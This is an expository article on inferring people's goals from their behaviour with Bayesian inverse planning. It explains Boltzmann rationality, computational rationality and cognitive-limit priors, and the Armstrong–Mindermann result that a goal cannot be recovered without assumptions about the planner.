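# Inferring people's goals from their behaviour with priors drawn from theories of cognitive limits

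## Why goals are hard to read off behaviour

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. People do this with one another, and engineers would like machines to do it too, since a machine can give better help if it can identify what its user wants. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time* (Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a woman called Janice, who keeps a jar of tea and a jar of coffee in her kitchen. On the first day the coffee is on a high shelf, and Janice takes tea. She may prefer tea, or she may not want to climb the kitchen ladder. On the second day both jars are higher. She fetches a stool to reach the tea, while the coffee would need the taller kitchen stairs. This is slight evidence that she prefers tea, although someone who dislikes heights might do the same. On the third day both jars are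 within easy reach and Janice takes coffee, so her choices on the first two days now look like reluctance to climb.

A *goal*, which many authors call "reward" or "utility", is a function that scores outcomes or actions. For example, it might add points for coffee or tea and subtract some for a climb. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *planner*, as *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses the term, is whatever turns a goal into a policy, including any skill, error and bias. A modeller could represent Janice's dislike of climbing as a negative score in her goal or, if she has a bad knee, as a limit in the planner on what she can do, and her behaviour may look the same either way.

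A *forward model* predicts behaviour from a goal, a situation and a set of limits. *Inverse inference* runs the forward model backwards, from observed behaviour to the goals, beliefs or limits behind it. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, point out that inverse inference depends on the forward model, because an observer with a poor account of how people act on their goals will misread those goals.

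### From goals to actions and back

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the inference as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. The forward model supplies the first factor on the right, the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with that goal would act that way in those surroundings. The second factor, the prior, is the probability of the goal before anyone has acted. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the product for every candidate goal and then rescales the results to sum to one.

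This example applies the rule to Janice with invented numbers. She is either a tea-lover or a coffee-lover who dislikes climbing, and each possibility has a prior of one half. The tea-lover takes tea nine times in ten wherever the jars stand. The coffee-lover takes tea eight times in ten when the coffee is high up, but only once in ten when both jars are within reach. After Janice takes tea on the first day, with the coffee high up, the probability that she is a tea-lover is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. The same choice on the second day raises it to 56 per cent. On the third day both jars are within reach and she takes coffee, which lowers it to 12 per cent.

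If the observer ignores the dislike of climbing and assumes that a coffee-lover takes tea one time in ten wherever the jars stand, two days of tea raise the probability of the tea-lover to almost 99 per cent, and after the third day it is still 90 per cent. Only the forward model has changed, not the behaviour or the arithmetic, yet the observer is now confident about the wrong preference. Statisticians call this *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model of the person and the process that produced the behaviour.

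The usual framework for a forward model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state holds everything about the person and the surroundings that matters for what happens next. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and the rewards give the gain or loss from acting. The process is called "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Baker and colleagues give golf as an example. The state includes the hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position, and an action is a choice of club and shot. The transition probabilities describe where the ball might land, and each shot has a reward of −1. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. An observer who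 wants to infer a goal solves the MDP once for each candidate goal and checks how probable the observed actions are under each resulting policy.

An ordinary MDP assumes that the person sees the whole state, so it cannot make sense of much human behaviour. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday morning and finds the door locked. A planner that knew the door was locked would not have gone. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles such cases by hiding some or all of the state. The person receives observations that depend on the hidden state and keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. They update the belief by Bayes' rule after each observation and choose actions based on it. Harold's walk is a good plan for someone who believes the library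 is open, but an observer must now infer both what he wants and what he believes from that one walk.

### What an observer can mistake for a goal

Baker and colleagues (2009) compare the problem with vision. Computer graphics calculates an image from a scene, while vision has to infer the scene from the image. Many different scenes would give the same image, so the image alone is not enough to identify the scene. By analogy, they call action understanding "inverse planning", and they call it ill-posed because the observations likewise fit more than one answer. They write that solving it requires strong prior knowledge of the structure and content of people's mental states, and a search through what may be a very large space of interpretations.

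In their example, a woman walking down the street pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be off to her next errand. Each explanation corresponds to a different forward model (a noisy planner, a goal that can change, a goal with subgoals), and all three fit her behaviour.

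Subgoals make goals especially hard to infer, because a model with enough of them can fit any path. A commuter who goes a block out of the way on the trip home may have wanted to stop at the post office, or may have just wandered. Bayes' rule helps with this problem if the observer gives complicated goals a lower prior. One small detour is then too little evidence for an errand. But if the commuter passes the same corner on the way home from work, from the doctor and from a meeting across town, an errand becomes the better explanation.

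False beliefs also make goals hard to infer. If Harold walks to the library when it is closed, he probably thinks it is open. But he might also be almost sure it is closed and want a certain book badly enough to go anyway. Because a weak desire combined with a confident belief predicts the same walk as a strong desire combined with a doubtful one, Baker and colleagues note that the observer's estimates of desire and belief trade off against each other. In practice, observers rely heavily on context to tell these explanations apart. At midnight on a Saturday, it becomes more likely that Harold badly wants the book and doubts the library is open. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

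Observers can also mistake limited ability for a goal. A chess player who blunders away the queen did not want to lose it, but an observer who infers goals from results will conclude that they did. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) makes the general point that people pursue goals with partial and approximate plans, and that they backtrack or fail outright. Human observers allow for this. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that most Bayesian models of how people read one another's minds instead treated the person being observed as close to optimal.

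Effort made the goal harder to infer in Janice's kitchen, and any behaviour can be put down to noise when no other explanation fits. But noise differs from the other explanations in a way that matters for inference. A false belief, a weak memory or a dislike of heights pushes behaviour in the same direction whenever the same circumstances return, while noise, as modellers usually define it, has no consistent direction and doesn't carry over from one occasion to the next.

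### Perfect rationality and Boltzmann rationality

Two assumptions about the planner are common. The simpler is perfect rationality, which means that the person follows the policy with the highest expected value. Ho and Griffiths explain that this assumption is appealing because, once the observer knows how much a person values each outcome, it predicts what the person will do in any new situation without further data. They also say that it is false, and point to the violations that psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s. When an observer uses the assumption to infer goals, it gives zero probability to any inferior action, so a single mistake rules out the person's true goal and no later evidence can make it possible again.

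*Boltzmann rationality* softens this. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and β sets how closely behaviour follows value. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows, behaviour approaches perfect rationality. With β = 2, an action worth one unit more than its rival is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Mistakes that lose more reward are therefore rarer, which seems right for people much of the time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, call this model the most common way of allowing for random deviations from the best choice, and cite Luce's 1959 work on choice as one of its sources.

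The Boltzmann rule can also be justified by limits on thinking. As *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes, Ortega and Braun showed in 2013 that a Boltzmann policy is best for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy, measured by β, for finding out which are good. Boltzmann rationality can therefore already count as a theory of a cognitive limit, though it is very general and does not include forgetting.

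*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives an everyday example of forgetting, in which someone goes to fetch a misplaced phone and, with a faded memory of where it was, looks in several places that seem irrelevant. Suppose she searches her coat, finds nothing, tries the kitchen, and then searches the coat again. She has wanted the phone the whole time but has forgotten that she already looked there.

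A woman looking for her phone searches her coat pockets, doesn't find it, and later goes back to the coat. An observer who assumes that she is perfectly rational and has a perfect memory cannot explain her return as part of the search for the phone. She would already know the phone isn't there, so searching again would take effort and gain nothing. The observer has to infer a different goal, such as getting her keys from the coat or going out.

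Boltzmann rationality allows that she is looking for her phone and treats the second visit to the coat as a slip. It goes wrong when she keeps returning. Suppose that β = 2 and that returning to the coat is worth one unit less than trying a new place if she wants her phone, but one unit more if she wants her keys. Each return then multiplies the odds in favour of the keys by about 7.4, and three returns multiply them by about 400. More data make the conclusion worse because the model treats each lapse as an independent accident, when all of them have the same cause.

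Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the same fault with a walk to work. A person can take route A, B or C to the office. B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. Most people would expect A again on the fifth day. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B with high confidence if the observer already knows that the goal is to reach the office. The model assumes that each action depends only on the present state, so the observer can't use past choices to predict future ones.

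The observer might instead lower β until the repeated visits to the coat are no longer surprising. But this assumes that the woman is haphazard in everything she does, so her well-aimed actions also count for less as evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared a fitted β with a fixed one on simulated biased behaviour. Fitting β helped, but even a tuned Boltzmann model could not always capture a systematic bias. Chan and colleagues found, also in simulations, that an observer who treats a systematic bias as noise can end up further from the truth than one who ignores the behaviour and keeps the prior. They also found some evidence that a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong amount did better than the noise model. Their simulated people had known biases and mostly acted in small artificial environments, so the results show how a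 wrong model affects an inference, but not how much of real human error is systematic in this way.

Zhu and colleagues propose including forgetting in the forward model. The person acts well given her belief, but the belief is wrong because it comes from a damaged memory. If she has forgotten that she already searched the coat, it makes sense for her to search it again. This is an instance of *computational rationality*, which Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023) describe in *Towards machines that understand people* as deriving predictions from policies that are approximately optimal given human-like bounds.

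### Whether the data hold an answer, and whether anyone can compute it

A memory model can explain why someone searches the same coat twice, but so can a careless first search, since a person who remembers only patting the pockets has good reason to go back. An observer across the room could not tell the two cases apart. An explanation is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Suppose the coffee is always on a high shelf, and a tea-lover and a coffee-lover who dislikes climbing take tea equally often. Watching them for a thousand mornings would not help the observer distinguish them, so one morning with both jars on the counter would be better evidence than all of those. An impossibility theorem states the problem in general form: without any assumptions about the planner, even complete knowledge of the policy does not determine the goal.

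*Computational tractability* is a separate matter of whether anyone can calculate the answer, at least approximately, in reasonable time. Inverse inference takes a lot of computation because the observer must solve a planning problem for every candidate explanation, and Baker and colleagues observe in their 2009 paper that optimal planning in a POMDP is already intractable by itself. Forgetting adds to the computation. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, the observer cannot see which memories have survived and has to sum over every sequence of memories that the person might hold. They put the computation needed to do this exactly on the order of |S|ᵗ × t!, where |S| is the number of states and t the number of steps, which is about 36 quadrillion for ten states and ten steps.

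Authors sometimes use "tractable" to mean both that the observed behaviour is informative enough to settle an inference and that the inference can be computed, but either can easily be true without the other. If the coffee is always on its high shelf, the calculation for Janice is short but never settles anything. A long record of someone's searches through a large house might contain everything needed to tell forgetfulness from carelessness, and still be far beyond exact calculation. Zhu and colleagues encountered uninformative behaviour on a small scale. On simulated behaviour with a true memory-decay rate of 0.4, their estimate at first hovered between 0.4 and 0.6 because different limits can lead to similar actions, and they needed further observations to identify the right rate.

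Building priors from theories of cognitive limits is meant to help with both problems. If people do about as well as their limits allow, an observer can discard every planner that does better or worse than that, which leaves fewer explanations to search and to tell apart using the data. Zhang and colleagues describe this as pruning the space of possible explanations. However, each remaining candidate takes more work to simulate, because a planner with a realistic memory is harder to simulate than one with a perfect memory. Pruning also helps only if the true explanation survives it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the inference is reliable when the modeller knows the limits of both the environment and the mind and has modelled them correctly.

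## How a theory of a cognitive limit becomes a prior

Two people with equally poor memories may search for a lost phone in different ways. One wanders from room to room and checks the same coat three times. The other goes round the house in a fixed order, so she only has to remember where she looked last. A theory of memory alone is consistent with both searches. Computational rationality adds the assumption that people make good use of whatever memory they have, so it predicts the fixed order. The theory acts as a prior because an observer who accepts it can rule out many explanations before seeing any behaviour.

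### The best program for a limited machine

A formal statement of the idea comes from Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*. They define an *optimal program problem*, which has three inputs: a bounded machine, an environment and a utility function. The machine has a set of possible observations, a set of possible actions and a set of programs that it can run. The environment gives the probability of each next observation, given what has happened so far. The utility function scores whole histories of observations and actions. The solution is the program with the highest expected score:

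P* = arg max E[U(h)], over all programs P that machine M can run

Here h is a history and U(h) is its score. The expectation averages over the environments the person has adapted to and the histories the program might produce in each. Lewis and colleagues took the idea from artificial intelligence, where Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined it in 1995 under the name *bounded optimality*.

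A machine running a program produces a policy, and a bounded machine can produce only a strict subset of the computable policies available to an unlimited one. The search for the phone shows how much smaller that subset can be. Suppose the phone is equally likely to be in the coat, the kitchen or the study, and the woman looks in three places. With a perfect memory, she can base each choice on everywhere she has looked. That gives her 13 situations to plan for (one before she starts, three after one search and nine after two) with three choices in each, so she has 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, policies, leaving aside those that choose at random. If she remembers only the last place she looked, she has four situations and 3⁴, or 81, policies.

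The memory limit leaves 81 policies, and optimality then selects from these. Eighteen of them cover all three places in three searches. These 18 follow six fixed orders, such as coat, kitchen, study, and differ only in where she would look after the third search. The other 63 repeat a place within the first three searches. One of them goes from the coat to the kitchen and back to the coat, which this machine can run but which isn't optimal. An observer who saw her do this would have to conclude that her memory is even worse than assumed, that she wants something other than the phone, or that she isn't making the best use of her memory.

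With the fixed orders, she finds the phone as quickly as she would with a perfect memory. An observer who watches an undisturbed search can easily see her goal but learns nothing about how good her memory is. The limit shows only when something disrupts the routine, for example when the doorbell rings and she comes back from the hall unsure where she left off.

Lewis and colleagues separate the computation needed to find the best program from the computation needed to run it. The modeller has to find the program, which may take days of computing. The person may have acquired it through practice, instruction, culture or evolution, so the modeller needn't assume that she worked it out in her head. Lewis and colleagues also distinguish good programs from good behaviour. A program that does best on average will sometimes do badly, so one poor choice doesn't show that the person is running the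 wrong program.

The environment in the definition is the one the person has adapted to, which may differ from the one where an observer sees her. Lewis and colleagues cite an argument by Anderson and Schooler that forgetting is an adaptation. In everyday life, the chance of needing a piece of information falls with time as a power law, so a mind that lets old items fade keeps the ones it is most likely to need. The same mind may do poorly on a memory test in which old and new items matter equally. An observer inferring goals also has to consider this difference between environments, since a guest who keeps reaching for a light switch on the wrong side of a hotel door is probably running a program that works at home.

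A modeller can explain odd behaviour by a cognitive bound, a past environment, or both. Lewis and colleagues credit a bound only if the same analysis without it fails to match what people do. Even then, they note, a different machine or set of past environments might have matched equally well.

### Deriving a strategy instead of fitting it

The modeller chooses the optimal program using only the utility function, without reference to the behaviour they want to explain. In ordinary curve fitting, the modeller instead adjusts the strategy until its output resembles the data.

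Lewis and colleagues illustrate the difference with an analysis that Howes, Lewis and Vera published in 2009. In the experiment they analysed, people heard a tone and saw a pattern at nearly the same time. They had to name the tone's pitch aloud and press a button for the pattern. They earned more points for faster responses, lost points if they pressed the button before speaking, and were paid according to their totals. People tend to space out their responses in tasks of this kind. Some psychologists attribute the spacing to a bottleneck that allows the mind to select only one response at a time. Others think people choose to space their responses because of what the task rewards.

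Howes, Lewis and Vera built a machine for each view, one based on ACT-R and the other on EPIC, two existing computer models of the mind's architecture. The ACT-R machine could select only one response at a time and the EPIC machine could select several, but they were otherwise alike. The time each mental process took varied, so a program that aimed for a very short gap between the responses risked getting them in the wrong order. A program could delay the button press, but it had to set the delay before the machine had finished processing the tone. Howes, Lewis and Vera took the utility function directly from the points scheme and then found the best programs for each machine. They did not tune either predicted strategy to the results, so any difference between the two had to come from the machines.

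A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a bound determines a strategy. Suppose that without a delay the two responses would on average come out together, and that the gap between them varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. Each millisecond of delay costs 0.1 points and a reversal costs 100. With a delay of w milliseconds, the expected loss is

0.1w + 100 × Φ(−w/50)

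where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The loss is smallest at a delay of about 102 milliseconds, with reversals on 2 per cent of trials. For a person whose timing is twice as variable, the best delay is about 166 milliseconds, with reversals on 5 per cent of trials. The noisier person waits longer and still makes more mistakes.

Suppose an observer sees the delay of 166 milliseconds but doesn't know the penalty for a reversal. If the observer wrongly believes the standard deviation is 50, a delay this long makes sense only if the penalty is about 3,200 points. The observer would conclude that this person cares 32 times as much about the order of the responses as she really does. The payoff was known in the actual experiment, and the machine was in dispute. When an observer is inferring goals, the payoff is unknown too, so the observer has to find the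 best program for every candidate goal as well as for every candidate machine.

### Building the forward model

For tasks with many steps, nobody can list the programs and compare them one by one. In *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*, which draws on a decade of work, Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues (2024) describe their research programme's approach to such tasks. They express each task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and use reinforcement learning to approximate the best policy. A simulated person practises the task many times and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more reward.

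A POMDP can represent several kinds of limit. Blurred vision makes the observations less reliable. A shaky hand changes the transition probabilities, since the actual movement may differ from the intended one. Forgetting damages the stored information that the person uses to form a belief. Time spent can lower the reward. After training, the simulated person has a strategy suited to all these limits together, such as looking twice at something blurred before reaching for it. Chandramouli and colleagues contrast this approach with more traditional cognitive architectures, in which the modeller wrote rules by hand to produce adaptive behaviour.

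They also say that such models are hard to build because decisions about rewards, training, parameter estimation and the choice between models affect one another. This could affect an inferred goal. If training stops too early, the simulated person makes mistakes unrelated to any human limit. The modeller is then assuming, in practice, that people do about as well as the training algorithm managed, rather than about as well as they can. When fitting the model to real people, the modeller may compensate by lowering the estimate of noise in their vision.

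*Resource-rational analysis* is closely related to computational rationality and often includes an explicit penalty for mental effort. It assumes that the person chooses the way of thinking that maximises the expected utility of the result minus a penalty for the time and mental resources used. An optimal program problem may need no separate penalty, since a slow program already loses utility if the task rewards speed. However, some people dislike hard thinking even when they have plenty of time. A modeller can represent that dislike, like Janice's dislike of climbing, as part of the goal or as a penalty in the planner, and has to decide which before inferring the person's goal.

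### Inferring the goal and the bound together

Once the forward model depends on a bound as well as a goal, Bayes' rule applies to both:

P(goal, bound | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, bound) × P(bound) × P(goal)

The formula omits the surroundings for brevity. To find the probability of a goal alone, the observer sums the results for that goal over every possible size of the bound. Multiplying the two priors assumes that goals and bounds are independent before anyone acts. That may be wrong, for instance if people with poor eyesight come to prefer well-lit routes.

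Cognitive theory supplies the form of the bound in this formula, for example that memories fade over time or that errors in judging distance follow a normal distribution. This is the *structural prior*. It gives every model without that kind of bound a probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise. Theory and experiment together supply the likely size of the bound, such as how quickly memories fade in most adults. This is the *parameter prior*, P(bound). Data can correct a parameter prior that is too high or too low, provided that the prior gives the true value some probability and the data are informative.

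The third contribution is the assumption of optimal adaptation, which is part of the likelihood P(actions | goal, bound). A bound alone only rules out what a person can't do. The forward model must also assign a probability to each thing she can do, and the modeller gets these probabilities by assuming that she uses the best program available to her. If several programs are equally good, as with the six search orders, the modeller must also specify how people choose between them, often by adding a small amount of Boltzmann noise.

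Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, set out a general framework in which the modeller imposes some of these factors and learns the rest from behaviour. In their main example, the person maximises

E[Σ γᵗ υ(s, u)] − α I(decisions) − β I(world model) − η I(belief updates)

Here υ(s, u) is the utility of taking action u in state s, and γ gives later utility less weight. Each I is a penalty, measured in information, for departing from some default. When α is high, the penalty for departing from default actions is large, so a person mostly keeps to them. The terms with β and η likewise penalise departures from her default model of how the world works and from her default way of revising her beliefs. The model can therefore describe someone who reasons badly from what she sees as well as someone who chooses badly given what she believes.

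Jarrett and colleagues describe the result of inference as a projection of the observed behaviour onto the behaviours that the chosen parameters can describe. Inference can therefore return an answer even for a person whom no setting of the parameters describes well. If someone forgets in a way that the three costs can't express, the method will still assign them values of α, β and η, and perhaps a mistaken utility. The costs are also general, and it isn't obvious which experiment would measure a person's β in advance. A bound on eyesight or hand movement is narrower but easier to measure separately.

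### Some limits and their sizes

Lewis and colleagues define bounds broadly enough to include memory limits, noise in perception and movement, and the time that basic mental operations take. The table gives five examples, with rounded textbook figures for adults. The actual values vary with the person and the task.

| Limit | A common formula | Rough size | What an observer who ignores it might infer |
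|---|---|---|---|
| Visual acuity away from the point of gaze | Smallest visible detail = m₀(1 + E/E₂), at E degrees from the centre of gaze | E₂ is about 2°, so detail 10° away must be about six times as large | The person saw an item and didn't want it |
| Eye-movement time | Duration ≈ 21 ms + 2.2 ms per degree | About 43 ms for 10°, after roughly 200 ms of preparation | The person hesitated over the choice |
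| Noise in aimed movement | Time = a + b log₂(2D/W), for a target of width W at distance D | b is about 0.1 seconds per unit of difficulty | The person prefers whatever the larger button does |
| Memory decay | Strength = ln Σ t⁻ᵈ, summed over past uses, each t seconds ago | Modellers usually set d to 0.5, so one use counts half as much when it is four times as old | The person wanted to repeat a search |
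| Planning depth | Choose the action with the best total over k steps, plus a rough guess about what follows | No standard figure, since k depends on the task and on practice | The chess player wanted to lose the queen |

Fitts's law, which Paul Fitts published in 1954, is a formula for the tradeoff between speed and accuracy in aimed movements. People's movements are noisy, so they have to slow down to hit a small target. Suppose a web page has two buttons at the same distance from the cursor, one half as wide as the other. Reaching the narrow button takes about a tenth of a second longer. If a user always presses the wide one, an observer who knows this can conclude only that she doesn't prefer the narrow one enough to take the extra tenth of a second. An observer who ignores the difference would take the same clicks as a clear sign that she prefers the wide one.

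Measurements like these are useful because psychologists usually make them when they already know the goal. A participant in a tapping experiment is told to tap two targets as quickly and accurately as possible, so her taps reveal her limits. An observer of everyday behaviour can then use the known limits to infer an unknown goal, provided the limits carry over from the experiment to everyday life. The time an eye movement takes probably changes little between the two. Planning depth is much less likely to carry over, since a chess master may think many moves ahead in a game but plan hardly at all when choosing lunch.

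### A walk with a scenic route

An example with one goal and one bound shows how much a parameter prior can do. A walker can take a direct route or a scenic route that is d metres longer. The scenery is worth v metres to her, meaning that she would accept a detour of up to v metres for it if she judged everything perfectly. She sees the difference v − d with a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ metres, and she takes the scenic route if the difference looks positive. The probability that she does so is

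P(scenic) = Φ((v − d)/σ)

Here v is the goal and σ is the bound. Suppose the scenic route is 100 metres longer and she takes it on 84 per cent of her walks. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, v − 100 must equal σ. She may like the scenery moderately and judge distance well (v = 150 metres, σ = 50 metres), or love the scenery and judge distance poorly (v = 300 metres, σ = 200 metres). Every other pair in which v is 100 metres more than σ fits too, and a longer record of the same walk would not distinguish between them.

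Now suppose earlier measurements put σ at 50 metres, give or take 5. The observer can then estimate v at about 150 metres. After 100 walks, the estimate would be uncertain by about 9 metres, partly because of chance variation in her choices. After 10,000 walks, it would still be uncertain by 5 metres, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from σ, and the walks provide no information about σ.

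If the observer is sure that σ is 200 when it is really 50, the estimate of v will be 300 metres, twice the true value. After 10,000 walks, the calculation would give an uncertainty of only about 3 metres around this wrong answer. More walks at that distance could not reveal the mistake, because the wrong values of σ and v together predict exactly the choices she makes.

The observer could tell the two explanations apart more easily if the distance changed. Suppose that roadworks make the scenic route 200 metres longer than the direct one. She should then take it on 16 per cent of walks if v = 150 and σ = 50, but on 69 per cent if v = 300 and σ = 200. From her choices at both distances, the observer could work out v and σ without a prior on either parameter.

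The observer can do this only by assuming a form for the noise. The model above uses the same σ at both distances, but people may judge long detours less accurately than short ones. Suppose that σ is really half the length of the detour and that v is 150. She would then take the scenic route on 84 per cent of walks at 100 metres and 31 per cent at 200. An observer who assumes a constant σ can match both figures with v = 167 and σ = 67, and would have no reason to suspect a problem. Observing a third distance would reveal the error, since with a detour of 300 metres she would take the scenic route on 16 per cent of walks, while the constant-σ model predicts 2 per cent.

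If the observer also allows errors with a consistent direction, she may be unable to distinguish moderate liking from love even with choices at two distances. If a detour of 200 metres felt like 500 to a walker with v = 300 and σ = 200, she would take it on only 16 per cent of walks. Her choice rates would then match those of a walker with v = 150 and σ = 50 at both distances. The structural prior excluded this possibility because under it errors have no consistent direction.

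### Can modellers make any behaviour look rational?

The walker example also illustrates the main objection to the approach. If the observer may choose σ freely after seeing her choices, almost any love of scenery is compatible with them. Critics of resource-rational analysis say that the same freedom exists throughout the field. A modeller can choose what the mind is trying to do well, which resource is scarce, whether that resource has a fixed limit or a penalty that grows with use, and over what period the mind has adapted. Models of attention, memory and language often use different constraints. Under the usual procedure, modellers also revise their assumptions when predictions fail, and with enough revisions they can model nearly any behaviour as the best use of some resource.

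Some of these choices make no difference until circumstances change. Suppose a person remembers four items from a longer shopping list. Her memory may hold only four, or she may be able to remember more with an effort that isn't worth making for groceries. Both models predict the same behaviour on ordinary shopping trips. If someone offers her a large prize for remembering eight items, the fixed-limit model predicts no improvement and the effort model predicts some. An observer who has seen only the shopping trips can't tell whether she was unable to remember the other items or didn't care enough about them to try, and so is left uncertain about her goal.

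When an experimenter states the odds of a gamble, for example, people often give them less weight than they should. They may misperceive the odds but choose well given what they perceive, or they may perceive the odds more accurately and choose badly. A modeller who assumes that people choose optimally will find a distortion in perception that fits their choices, whether or not that distortion exists.

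The best reply is to measure the bound separately, before looking at the behaviour it is meant to explain. A researcher could show the walker pairs of plain routes that differ by 50 metres and ask which is longer. If she is right 84 per cent of the time, her error in comparing distances has a standard deviation of 50 metres. Her taste for scenery doesn't affect the test, so the researcher can't adjust the result to suit a theory about that taste. Lewis and colleagues likewise describe calibrating the duration of mental processes to each participant in the experiment with tones and patterns.

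Measuring σ separately limits the modeller's freedom but can miss some of the walker's errors. Her σ covers every error in comparing scenery with distance, while the test with plain routes measures only her errors about distance. If the value she places on the scenery also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 120 metres, the two errors combine to give a σ of 130. A choice rate of 84 per cent at 100 metres then means that v is about 230, but an observer who uses the measured σ of 50 would again conclude that v is 150. Most behaviour involves several mental processes at once, which makes it hard for any experiment to measure one of them alone.

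Another reply is to allow fewer kinds of limit. Some researchers use a single limit for perception, memory and learning, on how much information the mind can carry from one stage to the next. Others take all their limits from one cognitive architecture, such as ACT-R, which modellers have already applied to hundreds of tasks. Either policy makes it harder to invent a limit to fit a particular case. It also strengthens the structural prior, so the inference suffers more if the chosen limit or architecture is wrong.

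Neither reply tests the assumption that people do as well as their limits allow. Someone who learns to picture the items of a list along an imagined route can remember far longer lists than before, with the same brain. This suggests that she wasn't previously running the best program available to her. A defender could answer that the bounded machine includes what a person has learned, and Lewis and colleagues do allow bounds that represent knowledge from earlier experience. This answer preserves the assumption, but an observer then needs to know what each person has learned before inferring what she wants.

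Some advocates of resource-rational analysis reply that they never claimed people are optimal. They use optimality to suggest which mental mechanisms to look for, and they learn something when people fall short of it. This is a good defence of the method in psychology, where the researcher usually knows the participants' goals and can see the shortfall, but it helps much less in goal inference. An observer who doesn't know a person's goal has no independent standard for how well she is doing, and may explain her poor use of memory by changing the estimate of what she wants.

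## What proofs show about recovering goals

An observer with a wrong model of someone's planner can still fit that person's behaviour by changing the estimate of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing more behaviour cannot rule out such mistaken fits unless the observer assumes something about the planner in advance.

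Their proof assumes the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her longer would add nothing. The observer only has to split her policy π into a planner p and a goal R. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if the planner turns the goal into her policy, that is, if p(R) = π.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

For every policy π and every goal, there is a planner that turns that goal into π. To prove this, let the planner return π whatever goal it receives. Janice took tea while the coffee was hard to reach and coffee once it wasn't. By the theorem, her choices are consistent with wanting only a tidy garden and having a planner that turns that goal into those choices.

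Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is harmless, because adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes the function but not the preferences. The second arises when an observer has watched a perfectly rational person in too few settings, and the observer can resolve it by watching her in more. An unknown planner creates a worse ambiguity, which more observation can't resolve because the observer in the proof has already seen every setting.

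Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, from the policy alone. The first combines the *indifferent planner*, which ignores its goal, with a goal that scores everything zero. On this account, Janice wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action scores highest at that moment, with a goal that gives one point for each action she takes and none for any other. Here Janice wants to do exactly what she does. The third reverses both parts of the second. Its planner always picks the action with the lowest score, and its goal takes away a point for each action she takes, so Janice does everything she does because she hates it.

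They also ask how badly things could go if a machine acted for someone whose goal it didn't know. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between its score on the person's goal and the best score that any policy could get. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy π the machine might follow,

max Reg(π, R) over all goals R ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R) over all policies π′ and goals R

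Comparing a goal with its exact opposite shows why. Suppose the best policy scores 10 on some goal and the worst scores −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. A machine whose policy scores 4 has a regret of 6. If the person's goal is actually the opposite one, the same policy scores −4 out of a possible 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, so one of them is at least 10. This is a worst case, and a machine might usually do much better, but it can't guarantee a regret below 10 if it can't rule out either goal.

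For an observer who uses Bayes' rule, the trouble is in the likelihood. The probability of a policy given a goal is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

Armstrong and Mindermann remark that this quantity is undefined without P(p), a prior over planners. Suppose Janice is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and her planner is either sensible, picking what she wants, or perverse, picking what she doesn't want. She takes tea. The probability that she wants tea then equals the observer's prior for the sensible planner, whether that is 90 per cent or 50 per cent. Seeing her take tea on a thousand more mornings wouldn't change this probability, because a tea-lover with the sensible planner and a coffee-lover with the perverse one behave identically.

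### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Janice's behaviour has 10,000 lines. No compatible pair of planner and goal can be much shorter, because adding one line that applies the planner to the goal would reproduce the same behaviour. The indifferent planner consists of those 10,000 lines and an instruction to ignore the goal, and a goal of zero adds one more line. So no other pair, including the true one, can be more than a few lines shorter than this one. The other two degenerate pairs are about as short.

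The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and goal. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages in which basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list, have short programs.

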